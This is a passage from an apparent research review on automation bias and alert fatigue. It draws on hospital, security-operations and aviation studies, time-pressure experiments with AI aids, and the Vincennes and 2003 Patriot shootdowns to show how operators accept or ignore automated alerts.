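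Independent information probably matters as much. A controller is already watching the aircraft on radar, so an alert often confirms something the controller has seen, and checking it takes a glance. A nurse with another patient may have to walk down a corridor to check an alarm. Wickens and colleagues found an exception among the controllers. Their behaviour was least satisfactory when a conflict was hard to picture from the radar display, because they then relied more on the absence of an alert and complied less with the alerts they received.

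The number of alerts matters as well as the share that are true. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined a control centre for upper airspace in West Africa, where experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts false. The share of false alerts was about as high as in the hospital, but these alerts came over 11 months, or roughly one a day. The nurses had about 21 alarms per hour of recorded care. A controller could check one false alert a day without falling behind, even if the false alerts damaged trust in the system.

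The hospital evidence has its own weakness, because nobody assigned the alarms at random. A child with a loose sensor sets off many useless alarms, and a nurse who knows about the sensor has good reason to finish another job first. A busy hour can also bring more alarms and slower responses. Slower responses may therefore reflect what nurses know about a patient or how busy they are, as well as any general loss of trust in the alarms.

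### Unread alerts in cyber security

Security analysts can mean different things by a "false positive". Suppose software flags an employee's login from another country. The software made a mistake if the login never happened, but if the employee is on a business trip, it correctly detected what its rule describes and there is still no attack. A better detector would prevent the first kind of alert, while the second requires information about the company, such as its travel bookings. An analyst may well close both under the same label. The hospital studies avoid this ambiguity because they recorded whether an alarm required action, so their 99% is not strictly comparable with a false-alert rate that counts only the software's mistakes.

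Surveys consistently show that analysts leave a large share of alerts uninvestigated, but companies that sell a remedy paid for the most recent ones. TechSpective (2026) reports on a survey that the research firm Ponemon Institute ran for Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security operations. The average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to manage them and investigated 37%. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which the vendor TandemTrace sponsored, cites the institute's own 2025 survey. In that survey, a smaller share of alerts, nearly half, went uninvestigated, and two-thirds of teams could not keep pace.

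The Ponemon averages imply very short investigations. A team of seven that investigates 37% of 4,330 daily alerts handles about 1,600 a day, or 229 each, which allows about two minutes per alert in an eight-hour day. At Erbacher's assumed rate of 12 alerts an hour, the same team would get through 672, or 16% of the total. Either software does much of the work, or many of the "investigations" are little more than a glance. The size of the backlog therefore depends heavily on what counts as investigating. The SANS paper assumes ten minutes per alert and calculates that 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts.

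Many centres now use software to filter alerts before anyone sees them. Boughton and Reid, in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations* (2025), surveyed 58 security professionals, recruited mainly through LinkedIn. Eighty-four per cent said that AI had succeeded in filtering or reducing irrelevant alerts, and one respondent said it removed 80% of "the junk". Only 19% had high trust in its recommendations. People can welcome a shorter list and still want to check what is on it. Neither a shorter list nor a survey of users' impressions can show whether the software also removed alerts about real attacks.

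### Triage and fatigue

A high share of unread alerts doesn't prove that analysts are doing a bad job, because the harm depends on which alerts they skip. Analysts who skip 63% of alerts at random miss about 63% of the attacks that triggered an alert, but they miss few attacks if the alerts they skip contain almost none. The Ponemon and SANS percentages are compatible with either case.

Sensible triage puts alerts in order of the harm that a check is likely to prevent for each minute it takes:

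value of checking = (chance that the alert is true × harm prevented) / minutes needed

Suppose an alert has a 1% chance of being an attack on the payroll server, where an early response would prevent $500,000 of damage. If the alert takes ten minutes to check, checking it is worth $500 a minute. Checking an alert with a 20% chance of being unwanted advertising software, which would cost $1,000 to clean up, is worth $40 a minute if it takes five minutes. The analyst should start with the payroll alert, although it is 20 times less likely to be true. Severity ratings are meant to reflect part of this, but a rating that leaves out the chance of a false alert or the time needed to check can put the list in the wrong order.

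Fatigue also leads analysts to skip alerts, but in a different pattern. An analyst who is triaging chooses based on the alert and the length of the queue, and returns to skipped alerts when the queue shortens. An analyst who tires during a shift may investigate an alert in the first hour and dismiss an identical one in the eleventh, even with nothing else waiting. A centre could look for this pattern in its records by comparing how analysts treat the same type of alert at different hours when queues are similar. It could also have a fresh analyst examine a random sample of the skipped alerts to see whether the team's priorities leave out real attacks.

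In the experiments, people who ignored alerts under pressure behaved more as if they were prioritising than as if they were tired. When Manzey and colleagues added a task, participants mostly ignored alerts that were true 10% of the time but kept checking those that were true 30% of the time. In the second experiment, people ignored fewer alerts in the second round than in the first. But each round lasted only about 13 minutes, so these results provide very little evidence about how operators behave at the end of a twelve-hour night shift.

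## What do operators do when alerts are usually right?

When most alerts are right, operators check fewer of them, as many students did in the chemical-plant experiments. Operators then make fewer mistakes overall, but they accept many of the alerts that are wrong.

Automation bias can lead to commission errors, in which an operator acts on a wrong alert, and omission errors, in which an operator overlooks a real event that triggered no alert.

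### How automation bias arises

Suppose an alert reports that a man has collapsed on a platform, and the operator sends a medical team, although a second camera clearly shows the man tying his shoelace. The dispatch log would look the same whether the operator never opened that camera because the alert seemed to settle the matter, glanced at the picture during a radio call without taking it in, or saw the shoelace and decided that the software was more likely to be right.

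In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe people using an automated cue as a shortcut instead of searching for other information. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey put more weight on attention in their 2010 review. They attribute the poor monitoring that researchers call complacency, and most automation bias, to attention moving away from the automated task. How far attention moves depends on the person, the situation and the system.

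Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how a habit of skipping checks could grow. Each correct alert raises the operator's trust, so they check a little less. When the system is accurate, skipping a check rarely does harm, which encourages the operator to skip the next one. A visible error lowers trust, and they expected this effect to be much stronger than that of a correct alert.

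Researchers can separate these explanations by recording what people look at and then asking what they saw. Someone who never opened the contrary evidence didn't search for it, someone who opened it but can't report it wasn't paying attention, and someone who can report it chose to discount it. Researchers can also compare busy and quiet periods, because competing work can't explain a skipped check when there is nothing else to do. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, notes that automation bias also occurs in people who have only one task, possibly because the software's output is hard to verify.

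### Students and pilots in simulated flight

*Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map on the same screen. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced events and told them which button to press. The eight flights, each about eight minutes long, included 100 events. The monitor failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Students with the monitor knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could check an instruction with a glance.

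Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. On average, they estimated that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so people can over-rely on a system even while underestimating its accuracy.

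Even so, the students with the monitor did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events the monitor got right and lost about six on the 12 it got wrong. A command centre might not accept that trade-off, because one wrong response can do more harm than several late ones.

Pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a test in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a fire warning, despite a reminder about five other indicators they could have checked. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that airline pilots in simulated flights tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An operator's sincere account of checking an alert is therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

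The same team tried making some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. But feeling accountable may not have caused the checking, since careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

Skitka also tested whether a second crew member or better training would help. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and in each pair the co-pilot helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems. Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone, so a colleague who shares the same screen and has other work is a weak safeguard. This result applies less to an arrangement like RATP's, where separate staff compared each alert with neighbouring cameras.

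Some training reduced commission errors, in which students followed wrong instructions, but none reduced omission errors. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions, compared with 2.59 for those who learned about both kinds of error and how to avoid them. Telling students that they must verify each instruction didn't reduce errors significantly, and neither did displaying the word "verify" beside it. Parasuraman and Manzey's review concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but Skitka's result suggests that training can still reduce it.

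Skitka then used written scenarios to find out whether people discount contrary evidence. In one, 70 students had to decide which of two aircraft engines to shut down when a computer and the gauges disagreed. They were told how accurate each source was, and most followed the more accurate one. They showed no overall preference for the computer, and a similar scenario about a car, with 69 other students, gave the same result. Skitka concluded that commission errors come from failing to look at other evidence. But the students were given both sources and had no other work to do, so the results show that people can weigh the sources sensibly, not that they do so while busy.

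### What happens after a first failure

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 56 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which valves and sensors sometimes failed. Three groups had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and a fourth had none. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it. To check a diagnosis, students had to click on the relevant readings, and the computer recorded every click, so the researchers could see which evidence each student had looked at.

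In one study, a diagnostic aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it wasn't unusually difficult.

Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to spot the mistake. Students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, but those who missed it spent no longer than when the aid was right. A supervisor who checked only whether students had opened the right readings would have found nothing wrong with those 11.

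For a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis. They then asked what the student had checked and what the readings had shown. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis:

| How the error arose | Opened all the necessary readings | Could report what they showed | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete check | No | Not applicable | 6 |
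| Looked without taking it in | Yes | No | 4 |
| Discounted the evidence | Yes | Yes | 1 |

Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall the readings properly. Inattention therefore explains most of the errors better than a deliberate decision to trust the aid. But recall is imperfect evidence here too, because three of the four inattentive students reported a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's wrong diagnosis. They may have misread it at the time or misremembered it after making their decision, as the pilots did with their cues.

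Students were much less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session if they had seen the aid fail at the start. Only two of the 44 who had seen it fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. Every student had received the warning, so seeing the aid fail appears more effective than a warning alone.

Trust fell sharply after the first failure and recovered slowly. Over two hours of work, 44 students rated their trust on a ten-point scale. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early error, and even then trust stayed below that of students who had seen no failure. A second failure reduced trust again, but by less.

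Students who had seen an early failure continued to check more than the others even as their trust recovered, opening about 97% of the necessary readings compared with 92%. From a trust questionnaire alone, the effect of the failure would have seemed to be wearing off. The failure and the final test took place on the same day, so it is unknown whether such caution would last for months.

### Why operators catch rare failures least

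People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Searchers who seldom find anything give up sooner. An operator who reviews alerts from an accurate system is in a similar position, because the operator must find the rare alert that is wrong.

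Operators are more likely to miss events when they watch for long periods. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It matters most for omission errors, because when the software misses an event, an operator can catch it only by watching without a prompt.

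These effects lead to what researchers call the reliability paradox, in which operators are less likely to catch a system's errors when the system is more accurate. For example, suppose software gets ten alerts in 100 wrong and the operator catches eight of them, so two get through. A better version gets only one in 100 wrong, but the operator now expects it to be right and catches only 20% of its errors. On average, 0.8 errors per 100 alerts get through, down from two, so the improvement is still worthwhile. But a manager who assumed the operator would still catch 80% would expect only 0.2 errors per 100, a quarter of the true number.

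The life-support experiment doesn't show the paradox developing over a single session. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 after 20 correct ones. The difference was not statistically significant and was the opposite of what the paradox predicts. The habit may take longer than two hours to form, or people may decide early on how much to check and then keep to it.

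### Newer experiments with AI

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, tested what happens when an AI's cues are deliberately misleading. Seventeen participants wore virtual-reality headsets that showed the view from a drone. As each object came into view, the AI marked it red for a target or blue for a non-target. Participants had 2.5 seconds to give their own answer. They knew that the AI was imperfect and that the final judgement was theirs. The paper's accuracy figures imply that about one cue in six was wrong.

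In night-time conditions, participants were right about 84% of the time overall but only 43.5% when the cue was wrong. Guessing would have given 50%, so the wrong cues seem to have drawn people towards the wrong answer. Every object came with a cue, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same people would have done without one.

Combining people's answers didn't help. The majority answer of a simulated team of eight was right 99% of the time when the cue was correct and 42.6% of the time when it was wrong. A majority vote works well when people make different mistakes, but here everyone saw the same misleading colour. A computer formed the teams by combining the separate answers of the 17 participants in every possible way, so all 11.7 million team decisions come from the same 17 people. The experiment can't show whether a real team would have corrected the error by discussing it.

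When the cue was misleading, even participants' most confident answers were right only about 58% of the time. Their brain activity still differed between targets and non-targets when they followed the wrong cue, which suggests that their brains registered the difference even though it didn't affect their answers. A program that used the brain recordings to simulate a team of eight got 68.3% of these trials right. These results are consistent with the life-support students looking at contrary readings without taking them in, although average brain signals can't show what anybody consciously noticed.

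*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports another experiment, in which participants judged whether images contained more dark or light cells and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. Unassisted participants misjudged 4% of those images, compared with 35% for participants given AI advice and 32% for those also warned about AI errors. The warning therefore did little while people were receiving the advice. In the second phase, the unwarned group still misjudged 24% of such images, compared with 15% for the warned group and 6% for the unassisted group.

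Effort and attitudes also affect whether people correct an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. In a command centre, an operator may likewise accept a wrong incident type if changing it means filling in another form.

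### Trained staff

Most of these participants were students who had learned the task a few hours earlier. They had no professional responsibility for the result and no experience of how the equipment fails in practice, so trained operators may do better. But they may also work with a system for years and see fewer errors than the students did, which could make them less vigilant.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all involved experts doing tasks that matched their work. Three other studies with experts and realistic tasks found only weak evidence. Many of the remaining studies paid online workers to make judgements in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. People with no reason to do a task well may accept an AI's answer to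 finish sooner.

Expertise doesn't always protect people from wrong suggestions, though. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

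*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) found a much smaller effect among people interpreting X-rays, who gave an answer before seeing the AI's feedback and could then change it. Wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by about 13 points both overall and among students. Answering first may have helped people resist the wrong feedback. The radiography study measured how far feedback changed people's answers, whereas the mammogram study compared cases with right and wrong suggestions, so part of the gap in the mammogram study could come from right suggestions helping the radiologists.

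The medical evidence therefore gives some reason to expect experienced operators to make fewer commission errors than new ones. It doesn't give a figure that a command centre could use, because a radiologist studies one image at a time, while an operator may have to leave a radio call to look at a camera.

### When is it reasonable to follow an alert?

An operator who accepts most alerts from an accurate system may be acting sensibly. If a check would reveal any error, it is worthwhile when

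chance that the alert is wrong × harm of acting on a wrong alert > cost of checking

Suppose that a wrong alert wastes 20 minutes of a patrol's time, that checking an alert takes the operator 30 seconds, and that their time is equally valuable. Checking is worthwhile if more than 2.5% of alerts are wrong. If only 1% are wrong, checking 100 alerts takes 50 minutes and saves 20. The operator should skip the check in that case, unless a wrong alert could do something worse than waste time, such as sending armed officers to confront an innocent person.

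The founding experiments partly support this objection. Based on the averages in Skitka's first experiment, students would have done better without the monitor only if it had failed on more than about 20% of events. The same calculation for the life-support experiment gives about 21%. Both figures are rough because they depend on assuming that all errors are equally harmful and that people would follow a less reliable aid just as often. But they show that a person can make errors because of an aid and still be right to use it.

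Accepting a wrong alert is therefore evidence of bias only when compared with how people handle the same cases without the aid. The unaided groups in the flight and life-support experiments provide that comparison. Another method, described in *Stuck on Suggestions*, is to record people's judgements before they see the aid's output, then count how often wrong output leads them to change a correct judgement.

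The researcher must also show that better evidence was available, that there was time to use it and that checking was worth the effort. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki proposed comparing how people check with an ideal pattern. An operator who checks as often as that pattern requires can still miss an error by chance. Manzey and colleagues adapted this idea by working out in advance which readings each diagnosis required.

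People also follow wrong advice from colleagues, so a study must compare automated advice with human advice to show that the automation matters. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a design that allows this comparison. Participants from the US Military Academy and the general public identified aircraft with advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and the advice varied in accuracy and stated confidence. If people followed wrong advice equally often from both sources, the problem would be deference to advice in general.

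Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that calling an error "over-reliance" can lead an organisation to choose the wrong remedy, because more training or a new procedure doesn't address every cause. A course on automation bias might help an operator who sees no need to open a second camera, but it would do little for one who skips a check they know is necessary because three other calls are waiting.

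## What changes when the operator has only seconds?

A deadline gives an operator less time to find out that an alert is wrong. The operator forms a belief as soon as the alert appears, but the evidence that could overturn it arrives gradually. The life-support experiments showed that automation bias also occurs without a deadline, but under a deadline the alert can determine the decision even of an operator who checks it properly.

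### How a deadline favours the alert

Psychologists often describe quick choices with evidence-accumulation models, in which a person gathers evidence for each option until the total for one reaches a threshold, and then responds. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* explains that a higher threshold makes choices slower but more accurate. People who favour one option before they look start closer to its threshold. An alert can have the same effect on an operator, and a deadline then makes the operator choose with whatever evidence they have.

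The head start is easiest to measure in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that something is true. Even odds have a log-odds of zero, and independent pieces of evidence add together.

Suppose an operator believes that 95% of a system's alerts are true. The odds are 19 to 1, so the operator starts each alert with log-odds of about 2.9 that it is true. If an alert is false and the live picture lowers the log-odds by 0.5 a second, the operator needs about six seconds to reach even odds. After three seconds, the log-odds have fallen by only 1.5, to about 1.4, which corresponds to an 81% belief that the alert is true. An operator who has to decide at that point acts on the alert, despite having looked at the right picture and weighed it correctly.

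Operators take longer to overturn a wrong alert when they think the system is more reliable. Given the same picture, an operator who believes that 80% of alerts are true takes less than three seconds to overturn a wrong one, while an operator who believes 99% are true takes more than nine seconds. If the camera takes two seconds to load, both times are two seconds longer.

Real evidence doesn't arrive at a steady rate, because one glimpse may be clear and the next ambiguous. The standard model adds random variation, so some operators catch the error early and others late. If operators weigh each glimpse correctly and choose whichever answer seems likelier at the deadline, the example gives these results:

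| Time to decide | Wrong alerts rejected | True alerts rejected | All alerts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.7% | 0.03% | 95.0% |
| 3 seconds | 20% | 0.5% | 95.5% |
| 6 seconds | 51% | 0.8% | 96.8% |
| 12 seconds | 81% | 0.5% | 98.6% |

Shortening the deadline from 12 seconds to 3 cuts the share of wrong alerts that operators catch from 81% to 20%, but lowers overall accuracy by only 3 percentage points. A study that reports only overall accuracy could therefore miss most of the harm.

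When most alerts are false, an operator starts out inclined to dismiss them. In the earlier video example, fewer than 1% of alerts were true, so the starting log-odds that an alert is true are about −4.7. An operator looking at a real assault would need more than nine seconds of equally strong evidence to believe the alert, so with a three-second limit they would probably dismiss it.

*Hitting probabilities for fast stochastic search* (2024) shows mathematically that as decision time shrinks towards zero, people choose whichever option they favoured at the start, regardless of where the evidence points.

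An alert may also affect how people gather evidence, for instance by making them look less carefully for signs that it is wrong. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* discusses a model by Strickland and colleagues that measures how automated advice affects decisions about whether two aircraft will pass too close. The example above leaves out any effect on how people gather evidence, so it may understate the alert's influence.

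### Does time pressure make people rely more on an aid?

Time pressure can improve results if it stops people from overruling a good aid. Stephen Rice and David Keller reported this effect in 2009, according to Tunstall and Rice's *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013). When people had enough time, they tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow it and did as well as the aid or better.

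*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) found that people in a simulated drone search depended more on an automated aid when they were under time pressure. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. Tunstall and Rice found that the benefit was smaller when targets were easy to find, presumably because people needed less help.

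Later experiments with airport luggage did not find the same increase in reliance. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 45 people to find guns and knives in X-ray images. Participants used a mouse to uncover a small part of each image at a time, so the researchers could measure how much they searched. One group had five seconds per image and the other ten. For half the images, an aid that was right 85% of the time first indicated whether the bag was dangerous.

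People searching images of bags for weapons were 90.4% accurate with ten seconds and 83.7% accurate with five, and the aid did not change the size of this drop. Most of the extra errors were missed weapons. People with five seconds searched less of the image before declaring a bag safe, and they knew that running out of time would also count as declaring it safe. A command centre has a similar rule if an alert closes by itself when nobody responds.

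Rieger and colleagues suggest that their participants had little reason to rely on the aid. Five seconds was enough to search part of a bag, and people were right 88.3% of the time without the aid and 86.3% with it. The researchers also point out that earlier studies used much stronger time pressure, which may have left people no choice but to follow the aid.

The shorter limit did make people rely more on their own expectations. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With ten seconds, people found weapons equally often in that quarter and elsewhere. With five seconds, they were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter. Experience can therefore give people a head start, as an alert can. When time is short, an operator who expects trouble at one station entrance may miss it at another.

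### Faster answers and more accepted errors

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measured speed, accuracy and reliance on wrong advice together. Participants recruited online chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. An AI suggested the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also gave a short reason that participants could check against the rules.

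In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Half saw a countdown for the whole session and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, which they could exceed. The other half saw no clock. One group saw the AI's suggestion with each puzzle. A second group had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. A third had no AI, and a fourth, omitted here, got one of these three arrangements at random for each puzzle. In the table, "poor suggestions" are wrong or inferior ones. Choosing an inferior medicine earned half a point towards accuracy.

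| Help from the AI | Countdown | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Poor suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 66% | 86 | Not applicable |
| None | Yes | 51% | 44 | Not applicable |
| Suggestion shown first | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Suggestion shown first | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

When the suggestion came first, the countdown raised the share of poor suggestions that people followed from 41% to 59%, a statistically significant increase. Yet their accuracy fell by only three points, compared with 15 points for people without the AI. As in the worked example, accuracy changed much less than the rate at which people caught the AI's errors.

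The faster group made a good choice, judging by the total score. At the average speeds in the table, a person who saw the suggestion first would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes with the countdown and 12 without it. But they would also lose about eight points with the countdown, compared with four without it. Those losses don't matter much in a puzzle, but in a command centre some of the mistakes could send armed responders to false alerts.

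The first experiment, with 159 people, found no clear increase. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a countdown. When the suggestion came first, they followed 51% of poor suggestions without the countdown and 56% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The design may have hidden the effect, because people who had worked with the countdown kept working fast after it disappeared. If operators do the same, a busy hour could affect how they check alerts in the quiet hour afterwards. The blocks were too short to show how long this speed would last.

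### What do experts do against the clock?

In another experiment, pathologists relied more on an AI when time was short, but did not make more of the errors the researchers counted as automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's predictions. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

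The researchers counted a case of automation bias when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% cutoff, which matters for genetic testing, and the expert then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 assisted estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7% each. The 280 include estimates for which the AI was right, so 7% is not the share of the AI's errors that experts accepted.

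In those cases, estimates were wrong by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers did not test whether this difference was statistically significant. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that a gap this large could easily arise by chance, because each condition had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely.

There is stronger evidence that the experts moved closer to the AI's predictions under the countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. Reliance can rise without increasing the number of biased decisions, because an expert who moves from 12% to 20% because of a wrong prediction has relied on the AI but has not crossed the 25% line.

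How researchers measure reliance also matters in face matching. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 members of the public pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants judged whether each pair showed the same person, then saw a simulated recognition system's verdict and could change their answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

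People changed their answer from "same" to "different", or the reverse, on 17.7% of pairs after a two-second view and 14.8% after ten seconds. Their first answers were worse after the shorter view, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more chances to switch. It was also reasonable to give the system more weight after two seconds, because their own evidence was weaker.

Shorter views did not produce a statistically significant increase in the number of system errors that people accepted, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few to rule out an effect. Wrong verdicts reduced the share of correct answers by 44% after two seconds and 31% after ten, a difference in the direction the researchers had predicted. The system alone was right on 92.3% of pairs. People using it were right on only about 78% to 80% at every viewing time, so having them review its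 verdicts lowered accuracy even when they had ten seconds.

### Looking before the advice arrives

Whether advice comes before or after the operator's own inspection may matter as much as the number of seconds available. In a second luggage study, Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds per X-ray, with a highly reliable aid, a less reliable one or none. When the advice came before people inspected the bag, the shorter limit reduced performance about as much with an aid as without. When it came afterwards, the shorter limit reduced performance only for people without an aid. Still, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone, and time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment.

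This is the clearest conflict with Rice and Keller, because one of the aids here was also highly reliable. The difference in time pressure may explain the conflict. People with 4.5 seconds can still form their own view and use it to overrule good advice, but people with almost no time may have no view to weigh against the aid's advice. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both tasks with the same range of time limits.

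The effect of a deadline also depends on which stage it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw an AI's advice. Giving people less time to examine the case did not consistently increase their reliance on the AI, while giving them less time to reconsider after the advice usually reduced it. The accumulation model can explain this simply, because here the person's first answer has the head start and the advice has too little time to overturn it. People are then less likely to be misled by bad advice, but they also benefit less from good advice.

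*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) compared fast and slow AI cues in a drone task like the one in their earlier deception experiment. The study again had 17 participants, who got 2.5 seconds per object. The fast AI gave its cue immediately and was right 78% of the time. The slow AI was right 90% of the time but took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds to respond.

People were right 50.2% of the time when the fast AI was wrong, no better than guessing, and 61.1% of the time when the slow AI was wrong. The researchers attribute the difference to the delay, which let people look at the object before the AI's cue could influence them. Simulated teams of eight were right 74% of the time when the fast AI was wrong and 100% of the time when the slow AI was wrong, which suggests that people's errors were more alike when the cue came immediately.

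The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the delay, because the slow AI was also more accurate. People normally trust a more accurate cue more, so accuracy doesn't obviously explain why participants were better at resisting the slow AI's errors. But some participants may have answered before the slow cue appeared, and so had no wrong advice to resist. One passage in the paper also describes the task as equally difficult throughout, while another describes it as alternating between low and high workload. The experiment supports testing delayed cues in a control room, but not setting a particular delay.

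Withholding the AI's suggestion until people have given their own answer slows decisions. With the countdown, participants in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment took 55 seconds per puzzle when they had to answer first and 41 when they saw the suggestion first. In an exploratory analysis, answering first raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70% among people who relied heavily on the AI, while others gained little. A dispatcher with a caller on the line may not have an extra 14 seconds for every decision.

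Showing operators more of the software's reasoning doesn't remove the problem of time pressure. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. More information about the advice helped people use it more accurately, but it did not reduce the harm from the shorter limit. Reading an explanation also takes up some of the time available for the decision.

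### USS Vincennes, 1988

Air-defence crews work under deadlines that no experiment can fully reproduce, because waiting may get them killed. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used.

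Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation compared the crew's accounts with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code, but a crew member reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. That crew member had probably left the identification equipment set to the area around the airport, where it could pick up a signal from a different aircraft.

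Crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, as an attacker might, but Aegis recorded no descent. Fogarty concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led them to unconsciously distort the data to fit that expectation, which he called "scenario fulfillment". An Iraqi aircraft had hit another American warship, USS Stark, the year before and killed 37 sailors, so the crew knew that hesitation could be fatal.

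The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. That is longer than people had in the luggage experiments, but Rogers was also directing the fight with the gunboats and relied on what the crew called out. The ship's large displays did not show altitude. To check the reported dive, somebody had to read the altitude from a smaller screen, wait and read it again. Nobody corrected the reports this way in time.

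In the accumulation model, the first report of a military code put the starting total closer to the wrong answer, and the false reports of a dive then moved it closer still. Extra seconds would not have helped while the captain was receiving the same reports. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate that was also tracking the aircraft, judged that it was not a threat.

### Patriot crews in 2003

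Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews followed software that was wrong. Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In both cases the system had classified a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile.

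The UK Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry into the Tornado in 2004. The Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, apparently diving towards their position. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence. The Tornado's flight path as it descended to land in Kuwait had met the software's broad criteria, which were meant to cover anti-radiation missiles from anywhere in the world. According to the inquiry, the criteria should have been narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

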